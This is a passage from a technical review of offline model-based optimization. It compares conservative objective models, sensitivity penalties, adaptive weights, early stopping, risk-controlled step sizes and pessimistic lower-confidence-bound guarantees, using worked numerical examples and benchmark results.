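p(x) = exp(f̂(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A design whose prediction is one point higher is then about 2.7 times as probable. (At one point they call the probability proportional to the predicted score itself, but their definition makes it proportional to the exponential.)

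Contrastive divergence is a standard way of fitting such a distribution to data. It starts from real data points, takes a few steps towards more probable points with some random noise, and then raises f̂ at the real points and lowers it at the points it reached. The COMs penalty does the same thing without the noise. Squared error has a probabilistic reading too: minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing p(y|x), the probability of the measured score given the design, if scores vary normally around the prediction. The full loss therefore fits a joint density

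p(x, y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)^α

At α = 0 the network only predicts scores, and at a very large α it mostly learns which designs are common in the dataset. The pointwise formula implies the same when rearranged as μ(x)/D(x) = 1 + (y − f̂(x))/α. If the prediction errors stay bounded, this ratio approaches 1 as α grows, so the ascended designs end up distributed like the data.

At intermediate values of α, f̂ has to serve as both the predicted score and the logarithm of the design's probability. These roles conflict when good designs are rare, because the best design in a dataset should then have a high predicted score but a low log-probability. Changing α only shifts the compromise between the two roles.

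Beckham and Pal tested this on points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. Only points on the spiral count as valid designs, and the reward is highest at the centre, which is off the spiral, so the best designs lie on its innermost part. They trained COMs with α = 0, which is plain regression, and with α = 50, which gives most of the weight to modelling the spiral. Samples from the original method bunched at a few peaks, because ascent without noise always climbs to a peak. Adding noise restored variety, but they found it hard to choose an α that put samples both on the spiral and near the centre. Since they report results only for the two extreme values, the experiment is weak evidence that no intermediate α would have worked.

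Their remedy is to train two networks. One models the density p(x) of the data, the other is an ordinary regression model f̂, and the search samples designs from

log p(x) + w f̂(x)

where w is the weight on predicted score. As they raised w over modest values, the samples moved towards the centre and stayed on the spiral. The formula has the same form as the one that Fannjiang and colleagues used for fluorescent proteins, with w in place of b and a learned density in place of a uniform one.

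Separating the networks also lets an engineer produce designs at many strengths from one pair of models, because w is used only during sampling, whereas changing α requires retraining the surrogate. However, the method needs a good density model, a requirement COMs were meant to avoid. That density may be harder to learn for a robot with 60 body measurements than for a spiral.

### Penalizing an unstable surrogate

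COMs penalize high predictions at particular designs. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, instead penalize a surrogate whose predictions change too easily. They add small random changes to the network's parameters and measure how much the average prediction over the dataset shifts. The sensitivity is the probability that the shift is at least as large as a threshold. Training then minimizes

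regression loss + λ × sensitivity

and chooses the distribution of the random changes, within fixed limits, to make the sensitivity as high as possible. They set the threshold to 0.1 and λ to 0.001 on every task.

The threshold affects the strength of this penalty as much as λ does, and a very low or very high threshold makes the penalty ineffective whatever the value of λ. Because a probability of this kind has no useful gradient, Dao and colleagues replace it with the average of a smooth upper bound, min(1, (shift/threshold)²). With a threshold of 0.1, a shift of 0.05 counts as 0.25 and a shift of 0.01 counts as 0.01. Every shift above 0.1 counts as 1, so reducing a shift from 0.5 to 0.3 does not lower the penalty. If the threshold is very low, almost every shift is above it, and the penalty does not push training to reduce them. If the threshold is very high, every shift counts as almost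 zero. In their tests on Superconductor and TF Bind 8, thresholds that were too low or too high reduced the true score.

This penalty is less directly connected to distance than the one in COMs. It measures changes in the average prediction over the dataset, not at the designs the search visits, and opposite changes at different designs cancel out. A surrogate could pass the test and still be unstable far from the data. But Dao and colleagues found that the penalty lowered prediction error on unseen designs in the two DNA tasks, including when they combined it with COMs. Adding it to COMs also raised the best score among 128 proposals on all six tasks they tried, by 0.003 to 0.036 on the normalized scale. Each gain was smaller than the variation between runs, although the consistent direction suggests a small real benefit.

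### Recalculating the weight during the search

In COMs, the multiplier α adapts during training and is not used during the search. The quantity set by hand is τ, although Yao and colleagues describe COMs as using a fixed weight tuned by hand. Their own method leaves the surrogate unchanged and adapts the multiplier during the search.

Their constraint uses the critic, the network trained to score dataset designs above proposed ones. A proposed design x must score at least as high as the average dataset design:

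average critic score over the data − critic score of x ≤ 0

As in COMs, a multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty, and the search maximizes

f̂(x) − λ × (average critic score over the data − critic score of x)

The weight α in the weighted sum of prediction and critic score is equivalent to the multiplier λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 means λ = 1 and α = 0.8 means λ = 4.

To choose λ, they use a standard result about constrained optimization. For any fixed λ, the best value of the penalized objective is an upper limit on what the constrained search could achieve, and the most informative λ is the one that makes this limit lowest. Finding the best penalized design exactly is too expensive, so they approximate it:

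1. Draw a set of random designs.
2. For each of 200 values of α between 0 and 1, find the random design at which the slope of the weighted objective is closest to zero, as it would be at a peak.
3. Discard any α for which no random design comes close enough.
4. Among the rest, keep the α that gives the lowest limit.

The search repeats this for each new batch of designs and periodically retrains the critic on its latest proposals, so the penalty changes as the search moves. But a slope near zero can also mark a valley or a flat area, and when the surrogate is curved, the chosen multiplier may not enforce the constraint. The method also needs a known distribution to draw the random designs from. For molecules and sequences, Yao and colleagues get one by training a network that encodes designs as points with a roughly normal distribution.

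The adaptive weight was compared with five fixed weights (α = 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1) on eight tasks, with a single proposal scored each time. No fixed weight was best on every task. For the brightness of green fluorescent protein, only α = 1, the setting that failed on the Branin function, beat the best protein in the dataset (3.74 against 3.53). Weights of 0.5 and below gave 1.43.

Among the fixed weights, α = 0.8 was best or tied for best on six of the eight tasks. The adaptive weight beat α = 0.8 on five tasks, tied on one and lost on two, TF Bind 8 and ChEMBL. Its average rank among the six options was 1.9, against 2.4 for α = 0.8. Much of its advantage came from the two tasks where 0.8 did badly, protein brightness (3.60 against 1.66) and penalized logP (21.3 against −43.3, with results varying widely between runs). Adapting the weight seems to protect against bad failures more than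 it improves on a good fixed setting. That protection is more valuable because an engineer without the ground truth wouldn't know in advance that 0.8 was a good setting.

With an adaptive multiplier, the engineer still decides how cautious to be, but does so by setting the constraint. In COMs the engineer chooses the allowed rise τ. Yao and colleagues require a proposal to be as typical as the average dataset design, and a looser requirement, such as being more typical than the bottom tenth of the dataset, would allow a bolder search. Thresholds like these are easier to reason about than α because their meaning carries over from task to task. But the engineer can't determine the right threshold from the data, just as the data weren't enough to determine the curvature in the one-variable example.

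### Evidence of too much caution

Chen and colleagues found the clearest signs that the COMs penalty can be too strong, in searches that start from poor designs with some variables fixed. To check whether the penalty had created false peaks on the Hartmann function, as they had proposed, they plotted each surrogate's learned surface. The COMs surfaces were mostly accurate but in places dipped well below the true function, which could leave a false peak beside the dip. This fits the pointwise formula, which lowers predictions most where ascended designs gather, including on the route to a good design.

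Although COMs slightly beat plain ascent on that function, they did slightly worse on three other tasks:

| Task | Starting designs | Plain ascent | COMs | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8, one position fixed | 0.077 | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Hopper Controller, 26 weights fixed | 144 | 288 | 285 | 292 |
| Phone network settings | 82.0 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 94.4 |

The figures are the designs' average scores, taken from the better-scoring of two versions of the method. Only the TF Bind 8 difference between plain ascent and COMs is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The results suggest that the penalty lowers scores slightly when the search has to move far, but much less than too little caution can.

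It is also unclear whether COMs itself or its setting of τ causes the false peaks. For their own method, Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.01 on the Hartmann function and the phone network, and to the usual 0.5 and 2.0 on the other two tasks. Unlike the τ in COMs, this τ limits how far the surrogate's average prediction can exceed a reference prediction based on similar designs. They don't state which τ they gave COMs on the Hartmann function. Running COMs there at several values of τ would show whether a looser constraint removes the false peaks.

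The comparison by Yao and colleagues gives another sign. On TF Bind 8, the single design proposed by COMs scored 0.439 in all ten runs, the same as the best visible sequence, so the search had probably returned its starting sequence. For a discrete design, ascent changes the probabilities of the letters, and the sequence changes only when a different letter becomes the most probable. A strong penalty can keep every change too small for that to happen. COMs was therefore probably too conservative on this task, though it was far from conservative enough on the Branin function.

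## Number of steps and early stopping

Conservative objective models (COMs) change the surrogate and then run ordinary gradient ascent on it. An engineer can also leave the surrogate alone and limit the search, by stopping it after a fixed number of steps. Each step adds η∇f̂(x) to the design, where η is the step size. If the surrogate's slope is at most L wherever the search goes, no step is longer than ηL, so after T steps

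distance from x₀ to x_T ≤ ηTL

Step size η and step count T therefore together limit the search to a radius of ηTL around its starting design, where L bounds the slope of the learned model. If the slope of the true score is at most M, the final score can't be more than MηTL below the starting score. This limit is of little use for a task like D'Kitty, where a small change in leg angle sharply lowers the score, because M is very large. The engineer also doesn't choose L directly. Two networks that fit the data equally well can have different slopes away from it, so the same T and η can allow different radii.

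### Why the step size grows with the number of variables

For continuous tasks, COMs use a step size of 0.05√d, where d is the number of design variables, so that steps are comparable between small and large designs. When every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a typical design lies about √d from the average design. That distance is 7.7 for the 60 variables of Ant Morphology and 72 for the 5,126 of Hopper Controller. Moving a design by a distance of 5 would therefore change each Ant variable by about 0.65 standard deviations on average, but each Hopper variable by only 0.07. With the √d factor, 50 steps allow an average change of 2.5L standard deviations per variable on either task.

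The step count alone is a loose limit in COMs. Suppose the variables are uncorrelated and a linear surrogate fits the normalized scores perfectly. Its slope is then 1 regardless of the number of variables, and 50 steps would raise the predicted score by 2.5√d, or 19 standard deviations for Ant. Most of the limiting therefore comes from the threshold τ on the average predicted rise.

Rescaling the variables changes this radius too. In Design-Bench, Trabucco and colleagues found that the gradient-ascent baseline did 1.4 times worse on Hopper Controller when it searched unnormalized designs and scores.

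### How early stopping differs from a penalty

In the one-variable example, where the surrogate was a straight line, stopping after T steps had exactly the same effect as a quadratic penalty. The match is only approximate for a curved surrogate. Along one direction, let

f̂(x) = gx − ½hx²

where g is the slope at the starting point x = 0 and h is the curvature. The surrogate's peak is at g/h. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the peak by 1 − ηh, so after T steps

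x_T = (g/h) × [1 − (1 − ηh)^T]

Maximizing the same surrogate with a penalty (λ/2)x² gives

x = (g/h) × h/(h + λ)

Both methods cover a fraction of the distance to the peak. When h is very small, the two designs are approximately gηT and g/λ, so they agree if λ = 1/(ηT). The table compares 40 steps at η = 0.05 with the matching penalty, λ = 0.5.

| Curvature h | Fraction covered by early stopping | Fraction covered with the penalty |
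|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Early stopping moves the design further than the penalty does in directions where the surrogate is strongly curved. A quadratic surrogate of many variables splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature h, so no single λ reproduces early stopping in all of them. If the surrogate is accurate in a direction with h = 1, the penalty loses 11% of the available gain and early stopping loses 2%. If the curvature comes from noise in the data, early stopping takes the design closer to a false peak than the penalty does.

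The difference is larger where the surrogate curves upwards (h < 0). With g = 1 and h = −0.4, the penalized optimum is at x = 10, while early stopping leaves the design at 3.0. At h = −0.6 the penalty is too weak to bend the surrogate downwards, so the penalized surrogate has no maximum, but stopping after 40 steps still leaves the design at 3.8. Early stopping is the safer control when the surrogate's behaviour far from the data is unknown.

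When steps are large enough that ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the peak and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.05 and h = 50, the distance to the peak grows by half at every step. A few large steps can therefore behave differently from many small ones with the same ηT. For COMs, Trabucco and colleagues chose the largest step size at which the search still followed the surrogate's gradient.

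The starting point also matters more under early stopping. If a surrogate has one peak and the penalty measures distance from a fixed centre, all 128 searches in a batch converge on the same design. Stopping early leaves them at different designs.

### True score against step count

When the step size is too large, the predicted score stops rising steadily. There is no similar sign of a poorly chosen number of steps, so Design-Bench used 200 steps for the baseline on every task.

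The published scores show that 200 steps is a poor choice for some tasks. On Ant Morphology, the baseline's searches started from the 128 best designs in the dataset, whose top score was 0.565. The best of its 128 proposals averaged 0.293, so taking no steps would have given a better result. On Superconductor, 200 steps raised the best score from 0.400 to 0.518.

Trabucco and colleagues tested how much the step count matters for COMs. On two tasks, they ran gradient ascent on a plain surrogate and on a COMs surrogate, and scored the designs with the ground truth after every step. Designs from the plain surrogate scored well at a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse after that. Designs from the COMs surrogate stayed at a steady, higher score. They used the ground truth only to plot these scores.

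The curves show the best score among the 128 designs at each step, which can stay high while most of the batch gets worse. On Hopper Controller, the best COMs proposal averaged 2.06, about twice the best score in the dataset, but the median proposal scored 0.375. A flat curve for the median would be stronger evidence of stability.

Comparisons between COMs and the baseline also mix the effects of the surrogate and the step count, because COMs takes 50 steps on a conservative surrogate and the baseline takes 200 on a plain one. At equal slopes and step sizes, the baseline can go four times as far. Running both methods at several step counts, as in the stability experiment, separates the two effects, but the headline scores combine them.

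### Why COMs use the same count in training and search

Using 50 steps in both training and search keeps the final design in the region that training penalized. A straight-line surrogate of one variable shows what happens when the counts differ. If its slope is s, then T steps move a design by ηTs and raise its prediction by ηTs². When the threshold τ on that rise is binding, training sets

s = √(τ / (ηT))

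so a search of the same length moves the design by √(τηT). The table uses the settings for continuous tasks, τ = 0.5 and η = 0.05.

| Steps in training | Steps in search | Learned slope | Distance moved | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Extending only the search to 200 steps quadruples the distance and takes the predicted rise to four times the limit of 0.5. Extending both the search and the steps used in training only doubles the distance, because training flattens the surrogate to keep the predicted rise at 0.5.

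The proof that COMs avoid overestimation on average has the same limit. It covers designs reached in T steps and gives no guarantee beyond that. If the search stops earlier, the guarantee is looser by an amount that depends on the surrogate's maximum slope and the distance to the designs that training penalized. If the slope is at most 2 and the nearest such design is 0.5 away, this amount can be as large as 1.

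Two details weaken it even when the search takes exactly T steps. Training ascends from designs throughout the dataset, while the final search starts from the best ones, and an average over all starting points can hide overestimates for those few. The penalty also applies only where each ascent ends, so the surrogate may still be wrong at earlier steps and send the search in a bad direction. Qian and colleagues' *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* treats the question of where a surrogate must be accurate as central to offline methods in general.

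### What a level curve can mean

A straight-line surrogate would not produce the level curve that COMs showed, because the design would keep moving for as long as the search ran. The curve may be level because the surrogate has a peak in the right place, so that further steps change little, or because training flattened the surrogate so much that the search hardly moves. In the earlier straight-line example with α = 0.033, 200 steps moved the design by only 0.1. A plot of that search would look very stable, but the design's true score stayed near 0.10 when 1 was available.

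COMs did better than this on most tasks. In the original study, their best proposals beat the best design in the dataset on all seven tasks, so the searches had moved away from their starting points. But when Yao and colleagues allowed only one proposal on TF Bind 8, COMs probably returned the starting sequence every time, and more steps of the same kind might have made no difference.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *SOO-Bench* to measure how stable a method is over the steps of a search. They argue that an engineer can't know when to stop, so a method's designs should score above the best one in the dataset throughout the search. Their tasks include planning spacecraft routes that minimize the required change in velocity, and users can choose which part of the score range to withhold. In the main experiments, they give each method only the middle half of the designs by score, run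 it for 150 steps and evaluate 128 designs.

For each method they compute two ratios:

OI = average true score over all steps / best score in the dataset

SI = average true score over all steps / best true score at any step

OI measures improvement and SI measures steadiness. The combined indicator, SO, is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

SO = 2 × average score / (best score in the dataset + best score at any step)

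On Cassini 2, a route with 22 variables, one search was perfectly stable because it never improved on the best design in its dataset, which scores −195.4 (higher is better).

| Method | Score at step 50 | SI | OI | SO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search on a plain surrogate | −57.1 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| ARCOO, which adapts its step size | −68.7 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Bayesian optimization on a surrogate | −100.7 | 0.86 | 1.66 | 1.13 |
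| CbAS, which samples from a generative model | −195.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TTDDEA, an evolutionary search with three surrogates | −245.7 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

(The raw scores are negative, so the ratios must use a rescaled score. Otherwise an improvement would give an OI below 1.)

CbAS had an SI and an OI of exactly 1.00 on all four of the unconstrained spacecraft tasks. SI alone would rank it first. SO ranks it below the methods that improved on the data, but SO has another flaw, which is that it can rise when a search gets worse. Suppose the best design in a dataset scores 1 and a search scores 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 over four steps. Its average is 1.5, so its SO is 3/(1 + 2) = 1.0, the same as that of a search that never leaves that best design. If the second score falls from 2 to 1.5 and the others stay the same, SO rises to 1.1.

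OI does not have this problem. It gives the average score, relative to the best design in the dataset, that an engineer would get by stopping at a random step, which is useful to someone with no stopping rule. A plot of the true score against the distance moved would show whether a method's score holds steady because its surrogate is accurate or because the designs have stopped moving. Without the ground truth, an engineer can still plot distance against step count. If the distance stops growing early, a steady score at later steps does not show whether the surrogate is accurate further out.

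Qian, Zhu and colleagues found that a conservative method for tasks with constraints was fairly stable in some cases but often stagnated at poor designs, which they attribute to the method being too strict. Other methods looked very stable, then got worse between steps 100 and 150. Stability up to a given step is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay stable if run for longer.

### Step sizes that respond to risk

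A fixed step count lets every search move equally far, whether it heads toward designs well covered by the data or away from them. *Degradation-Resistant Offline Optimization via Accumulative Risk Control* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCOO, which shortens the steps as the search moves away from the data. ARCOO trains one network with two outputs, an ordinary surrogate and an "energy". Training lowers the energy for designs in the dataset and raises it for designs reached by K steps of noisy ascent on the surrogate.

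The search multiplies the surrogate's gradient by

R(x) = m × (E_high − E(x)) / (E_high − E_low)

Here E(x) is the energy of the current design, E_low is the average energy of a batch of the best dataset designs, and E_high is the average energy after K noisy steps from that batch. The step size is m near the best designs, m/2 when the energy is halfway to E_high, and zero at E_high. Above E_high the formula gives a negative step size, which would reverse the search unless the software cuts it off at zero.

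In the one-variable example, the surrogate has a slope of 1 everywhere. Suppose the energy rises in proportion to distance and reaches E_high at x = 2. With m = 0.05, the search is at 1.27 after 40 steps and 1.99 after 200, and it never passes 2, so the engineer can safely let it run. Its steps are identical to those of gradient ascent with a penalty of strength 0.5, which happened to be the best strength in that example.

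However, the position of E_high depends on K. Without noise, 40 steps of size 0.05 put it at x = 2, and 160 steps put it at x = 8, where the true score is −8. In ARCOO, K rather than T sets the radius, so there is no need to choose T.

Lu and colleagues justify the energy with a bound on the surrogate's average overestimate after k noisy steps. The bound grows as the distribution of designs moves away from the data, but the actual overestimate may not, so the energy may also stop a search from reaching distant designs that the surrogate predicts well.

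In the ARCOO paper's experiments, ARCOO's designs averaged 1.52 times the best score in the dataset, the highest of the methods compared. In SOO-Bench, it often had the best result after 150 steps, despite some deterioration. At step 50, CMA-ES with no control on risk scored higher than ARCOO on three of the four unconstrained spacecraft tasks. Its lead was nearly twice the variation between runs on Cassini 2, but well within that variation on Rosetta. Lu and Qian co-wrote both papers, so SOO-Bench is not an independent test of ARCOO.

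Slowing down does not help a design that has already gone too far. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, observe that ARCOO's steps usually shrink to almost nothing in risky regions, and they reverse the search there instead. Their method, COOREM, handles tasks in which some designs are invalid, such as a beam that would break under its load. It learns one energy for distance from the data and another for breaking the constraints, and converts each into a factor R that is high when the risk is low. The multiplier on the gradient is

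(R_data − 0.1 × max R_data) × (1.1 × max R_valid − R_valid)

If both factors range from 0 to 1, the multiplier has these values at the extremes:

| Position of the design | Multiplier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Near the data, valid | 0.09 | Ordinary step forward |
| Near the data, invalid | 0.99 | Large step forward, to leave the invalid region |
| Far from the data, apparently valid | −0.01 | Small step back |
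| Far from the data, invalid | −0.11 | Larger step back |

The search reverses when R_data falls below a tenth of its maximum, so the 0.1 in the formula is another parameter that controls the radius. To reverse, the search follows the surrogate's gradient downhill. With one variable, this leads back to the data, but with many variables it may not, and the gradient is least reliable in the regions where COOREM reverses it.

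Zhu and colleagues tested COOREM on five tasks where lower scores are better. On a welded beam, the best valid design in the dataset scored 7.08 and COOREM's scored 2.93, against a known optimum of 1.67. On one version of the Cassini 1 route, COOREM reduced the score from 22.44 to 7.84. On another version, its design scored 12.92, slightly worse than the 11.92 already in the dataset, but the other offline methods found no valid design on either version. Replacing the adaptive steps with ordinary gradient ascent removed the improvement on the welded beam, because the search moved on to overestimated designs.

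A single multiplier changes the length or sign of a step but leaves it on the same line, so it can't correct a surrogate that gives too much weight to the wrong variables. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* replaces the step size with a vector, chosen at each point by a policy learned from the dataset. In the earlier two-variable example, a vector could take the search to (2, 0.2), whereas any single step size keeps it on the diagonal. The policy learns from the same limited data as the surrogate, so it may make similar mistakes.

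Researchers have since applied energy models to problems with several competing goals. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) trains an energy model to flag risky designs and uses it to guide another model, which generates designs from preferences such as how much effectiveness matters relative to toxicity.

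## What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism gives a lower bound on the true score of the design a search returns, provided the engineer can bound the surrogate's error at every design. Penalty weights, thresholds and step counts limit how far the search goes, but they don't provide such a bound.

Suppose the engineer knows a width b(x) for each design x, such that

f̂(x) − b(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f̂(x) + b(x)

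The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound (LCB). Pessimism chooses the design with the highest LCB, written x̂ here. For every design x, the true score of x̂ then satisfies

f(x̂) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x)

The proof takes three lines:

1. f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − b(x̂), because the lower bound holds at x̂.
2. f̂(x̂) − b(x̂) ≥ f̂(x) − b(x), because no design has a higher LCB than x̂.
3. f̂(x) − b(x) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x), because the prediction at x is at most b(x) below the true score.

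In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) attribute this inequality to a 2020 theorem by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, though they believe it was already folklore. They note that the inequality holds whatever the structure of the problem.

The bound on the loss depends only on the width at the design used for comparison, however uncertain the surrogate is elsewhere, including at the chosen design. Against the best possible design x*, the loss is at most 2b(x*). If the data cover x* poorly, another comparison may give a stronger guarantee. For example, if some design has a true score of 0.9 and a width of 0.02, the chosen design's true score is at least 0.86. The engineer doesn't need to know which design gives the strongest guarantee, because the inequality holds for all of them at once.

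The proof uses the two halves of the interval in different places. Line 1 limits overestimation at the chosen design. The search could choose any design, so that limit must hold for every design. Line 3 limits underestimation, but only at the comparison design.

### Plain maximization

Choosing the design with the highest prediction, x̃, gives a weaker result by the same kind of argument:

f(x̃) ≥ f(x) − b(x) − b(x̃)

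The loss now includes the width at the chosen design, which is often large because high predictions tend to occur where errors are large. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation, since the choice and the error depend on the same data. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from recorded experience. Choosing a single design is the special case with one decision.

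Suppose one design has a true score of 1 and 100 measurements, while 50 others each have a true score of 0 and one measurement. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 50 single measurements averages about 2.2, so picking the design with the highest average selects a worthless one more than 99.9% of the time. Widths of 0.37 for the well-measured design and 3.72 for the others cover all 51 true scores with a probability of at least 95%. If these widths are subtracted from the averages before picking, a worthless design wins only if its one measurement exceeds about 4.35, which happens in about one dataset in 3,000.

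### Three designs and one multiplier

| Design | Prediction | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

Plain maximization picks C, which could score as little as 0.50. Pessimism picks B, which scores at least 0.70.

An engineer can adjust the caution by multiplying every width by a number κ and choosing the design with the highest f̂(x) − κb(x). Designs C and B tie when 1.10 − 0.60κ = 0.82 − 0.12κ, at κ = 0.58. Designs B and A tie when 0.82 − 0.12κ = 0.70 − 0.05κ, at κ = 1.71. The engineer therefore chooses C when κ is below 0.58, B when it is between 0.58 and 1.71, and A when it is above 1.71.

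The multiplier κ sets the penalty's strength, and b(x) sets its shape. In the earlier one-variable example, the surrogate f̂(x) = x overestimated the true score by exactly 0.25x², so b(x) = 0.25x² is a valid width. Maximizing x − 0.25κx² is the same as using the earlier penalty with λ = κ/2, and κ = 1 gives the best strength, λ = 0.5. If an engineer knows valid widths, the full guarantee holds at κ = 1 and the strength needs no tuning. Usually the engineer knows the widths only up to an unknown factor, which makes choosing κ as hard as choosing λ.

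Repeating the three-line proof with κ in place gives

f(chosen design) ≥ f(x) − (1 + κ) b(x) − (1 − κ) b(chosen design)

| κ | Rule | Largest possible loss against x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pessimism: highest lower bound | 2b(x) |
| 0.5 | Partial pessimism | 1.5b(x) + 0.5b(chosen) |
| 0 | Plain maximization | b(x) + b(chosen) |
| −1 | Optimism: highest upper bound | 2b(chosen) |

Widths that are too narrow have the same effect as a smaller κ. If the engineer's widths are half as large as they should be, a rule meant to be fully pessimistic effectively uses κ = 0.5, and the guarantee again depends on the uncertainty at the chosen design.

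### Where valid widths come from

Jin and colleagues require the intervals to cover the true values at all designs simultaneously with high probability. Covering each design separately with 95% probability isn't enough, because about 50 of 1,000 intervals would miss their true values, and a search for the highest lower bound tends to find the intervals that lie above them.

Repeated measurement gives the simplest valid widths. If a laboratory measures each of k designs n times, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, then the width

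s × √(2 ln(k/δ) / n)

covers all k averages with a probability of at least 1 − δ (for the small values of δ used in practice). With 100 designs, four measurements each, s = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.19. Halving it takes four times as many measurements, but going from 100 designs to 10,000 widens it by only 27%.

Interval widths can be needlessly large when the formula assumes only that scores fall in a limited range, as *Hoeffding-style* formulas do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes these widths as "overly pessimistic". The alternative is to use the variance observed in the data, which gives a narrower interval to a design with consistent measurements.

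Measurement alone leaves every unmeasured design with an infinite width, so extending the widths beyond the dataset requires a model. If the true score is a weighted sum of known features φ(x), Jin and colleagues use

b(x) = β √(φ(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x)), where Λ = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The matrix Λ records how often each direction in feature space occurs in the data, and λ is a small regularization constant. Suppose the features mark the presence of two mutations, λ is 1, and the dataset has 99 proteins with only the first mutation and three with only the second. The width is then 0.10β for a protein with only the first mutation, 0.50β for one with only the second, and 0.51β for one with both. No protein in the dataset has both mutations, but the width for such a protein is barely larger than for one with only the rarer mutation. A pessimistic search can choose the protein with both and so improve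 on every measured design.

These widths are valid only if the true score is a weighted sum of the features. In the one-variable example, the straight line's width at x = 10 shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate, but its prediction there remains 25 points too high. The multiplier β must also grow with the number of features, so the guarantee weakens for models with many features.

Gaussian processes, which predict a design's score from its similarity to measured designs, allow more flexible functions. Jin and colleagues derive widths for kernel regression, a method with the same formula for uncertainty. Suppose one design has nine measurements, the similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ is 1. The width is then

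β √(1 − 0.9 × similarity²)

| Similarity to the measured design | Width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32β |
| 0.9 | 0.52β |
| 0.5 | 0.88β |
| 0 | 1.00β |

Here the engineer must assume that the true function is about as smooth as the similarity measure implies. The D'Kitty robot's score drops abruptly, which would violate that assumption for any measure that treats small changes in leg angle as unimportant.

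An ensemble of neural networks also produces a spread of predictions, but the networks can share an error, and no formula of this kind links the spread to the distance from the true score. Trabucco and colleagues tested a baseline that maximizes the lowest prediction in an ensemble, which is a pessimistic search if that prediction is a valid lower bound. On Ant Morphology, the best of its 128 proposals averaged 0.479 and the median proposal 0.185, while the best design in the dataset scores 0.565. If the lowest prediction had been a true lower bound, had matched the data and had risen during the search, a search starting from that design could not have ended below 0.565. The most likely explanation is that the lowest prediction was not a valid lower bound. Maximizing the ensemble's average prediction did about as well, at 0.445, given the variation between runs.

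Fannjiang and colleagues' intervals for fluorescent proteins have a proven guarantee, but it holds for designs drawn from a chosen distribution, not for every design at once.

### The guarantee for conservative objective models

COMs aim to make the surrogate itself a lower bound. If a function L never exceeds the true score and x̂ maximizes L, then

f(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x)

for every x. The loss against x is therefore at most f(x) − L(x), the amount by which L underestimates that design. A lower bound is useful only if it is close to the truth at some good design. For scores between 0 and 1, the constant function L = −1,000 is a valid lower bound, but every design maximizes it.

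Proposition 1 of Trabucco and colleagues concludes that, for designs reached by T ascent steps from the dataset,

mean of f̂ ≤ mean of f

They make these assumptions:

- The penalty weight α is large enough. They give no formula for how large.
- The slopes of the true function and the surrogate are both bounded, and the surrogate's bound is sufficiently larger.
- The network is so wide, and its learning rate so small, that a linear approximation describes its training.
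- The ascent includes some random noise, so that it has a chance of reaching any design.

The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that COMs "never overestimate the values" of unfamiliar designs close to the data. The proposition can't support this because it is a statement about averages. Suppose the surrogate underestimates 90% of the ascended designs by 0.2 and overestimates the other 10% by 1.5. The mean error is −0.03, so the proposition's conclusion holds. But if the designs have similar true scores, the ones with the highest predictions are those the surrogate overestimates.

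The earlier two-region example fails differently. At α = 0.5, COMs ranked region A, where designs score 0, above region B, where they score 1. The ascended designs had a mean prediction of 0.10 and a mean true score of 0.60, so the proposition's conclusion easily held. But the proposition doesn't limit how much the surrogate may underestimate good designs, and line 3 of the pessimism proof requires such a limit.

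The published proof also has a gap. It relies on the claim that the penalty never raises the mean prediction for ascended designs at any training step, but a simple example contradicts this. Suppose 90% of the dataset lies in region A and 10% in region B, the ascended designs split 60% to 40%, and training on one region does not affect the other. One step on the penalty raises the prediction for A in proportion to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and lowers the prediction for B by the same amount. Most ascended designs are in A, so their mean prediction rises. If the split stays fixed, training still ends with their mean prediction exactly α below their true mean, so the proof's conclusion holds in this example even though its argument fails.

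In practice, COMs adjust α until the average predicted rise meets the threshold τ. This procedure does not ensure that α is large enough for the proposition to apply.

### Is pessimism better in the worst case?

Xiao and colleagues raise the main objection to treating pessimism as the optimal rule. They consider k designs, where design i has nᵢ noisy measurements and no model links one design to another. With widths proportional to 1/√nᵢ, they compare all the rules from κ = −1 to κ = 1. Each of these rules has a worst-case expected loss of at most

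12 √(ln(k/δ) / n_min)

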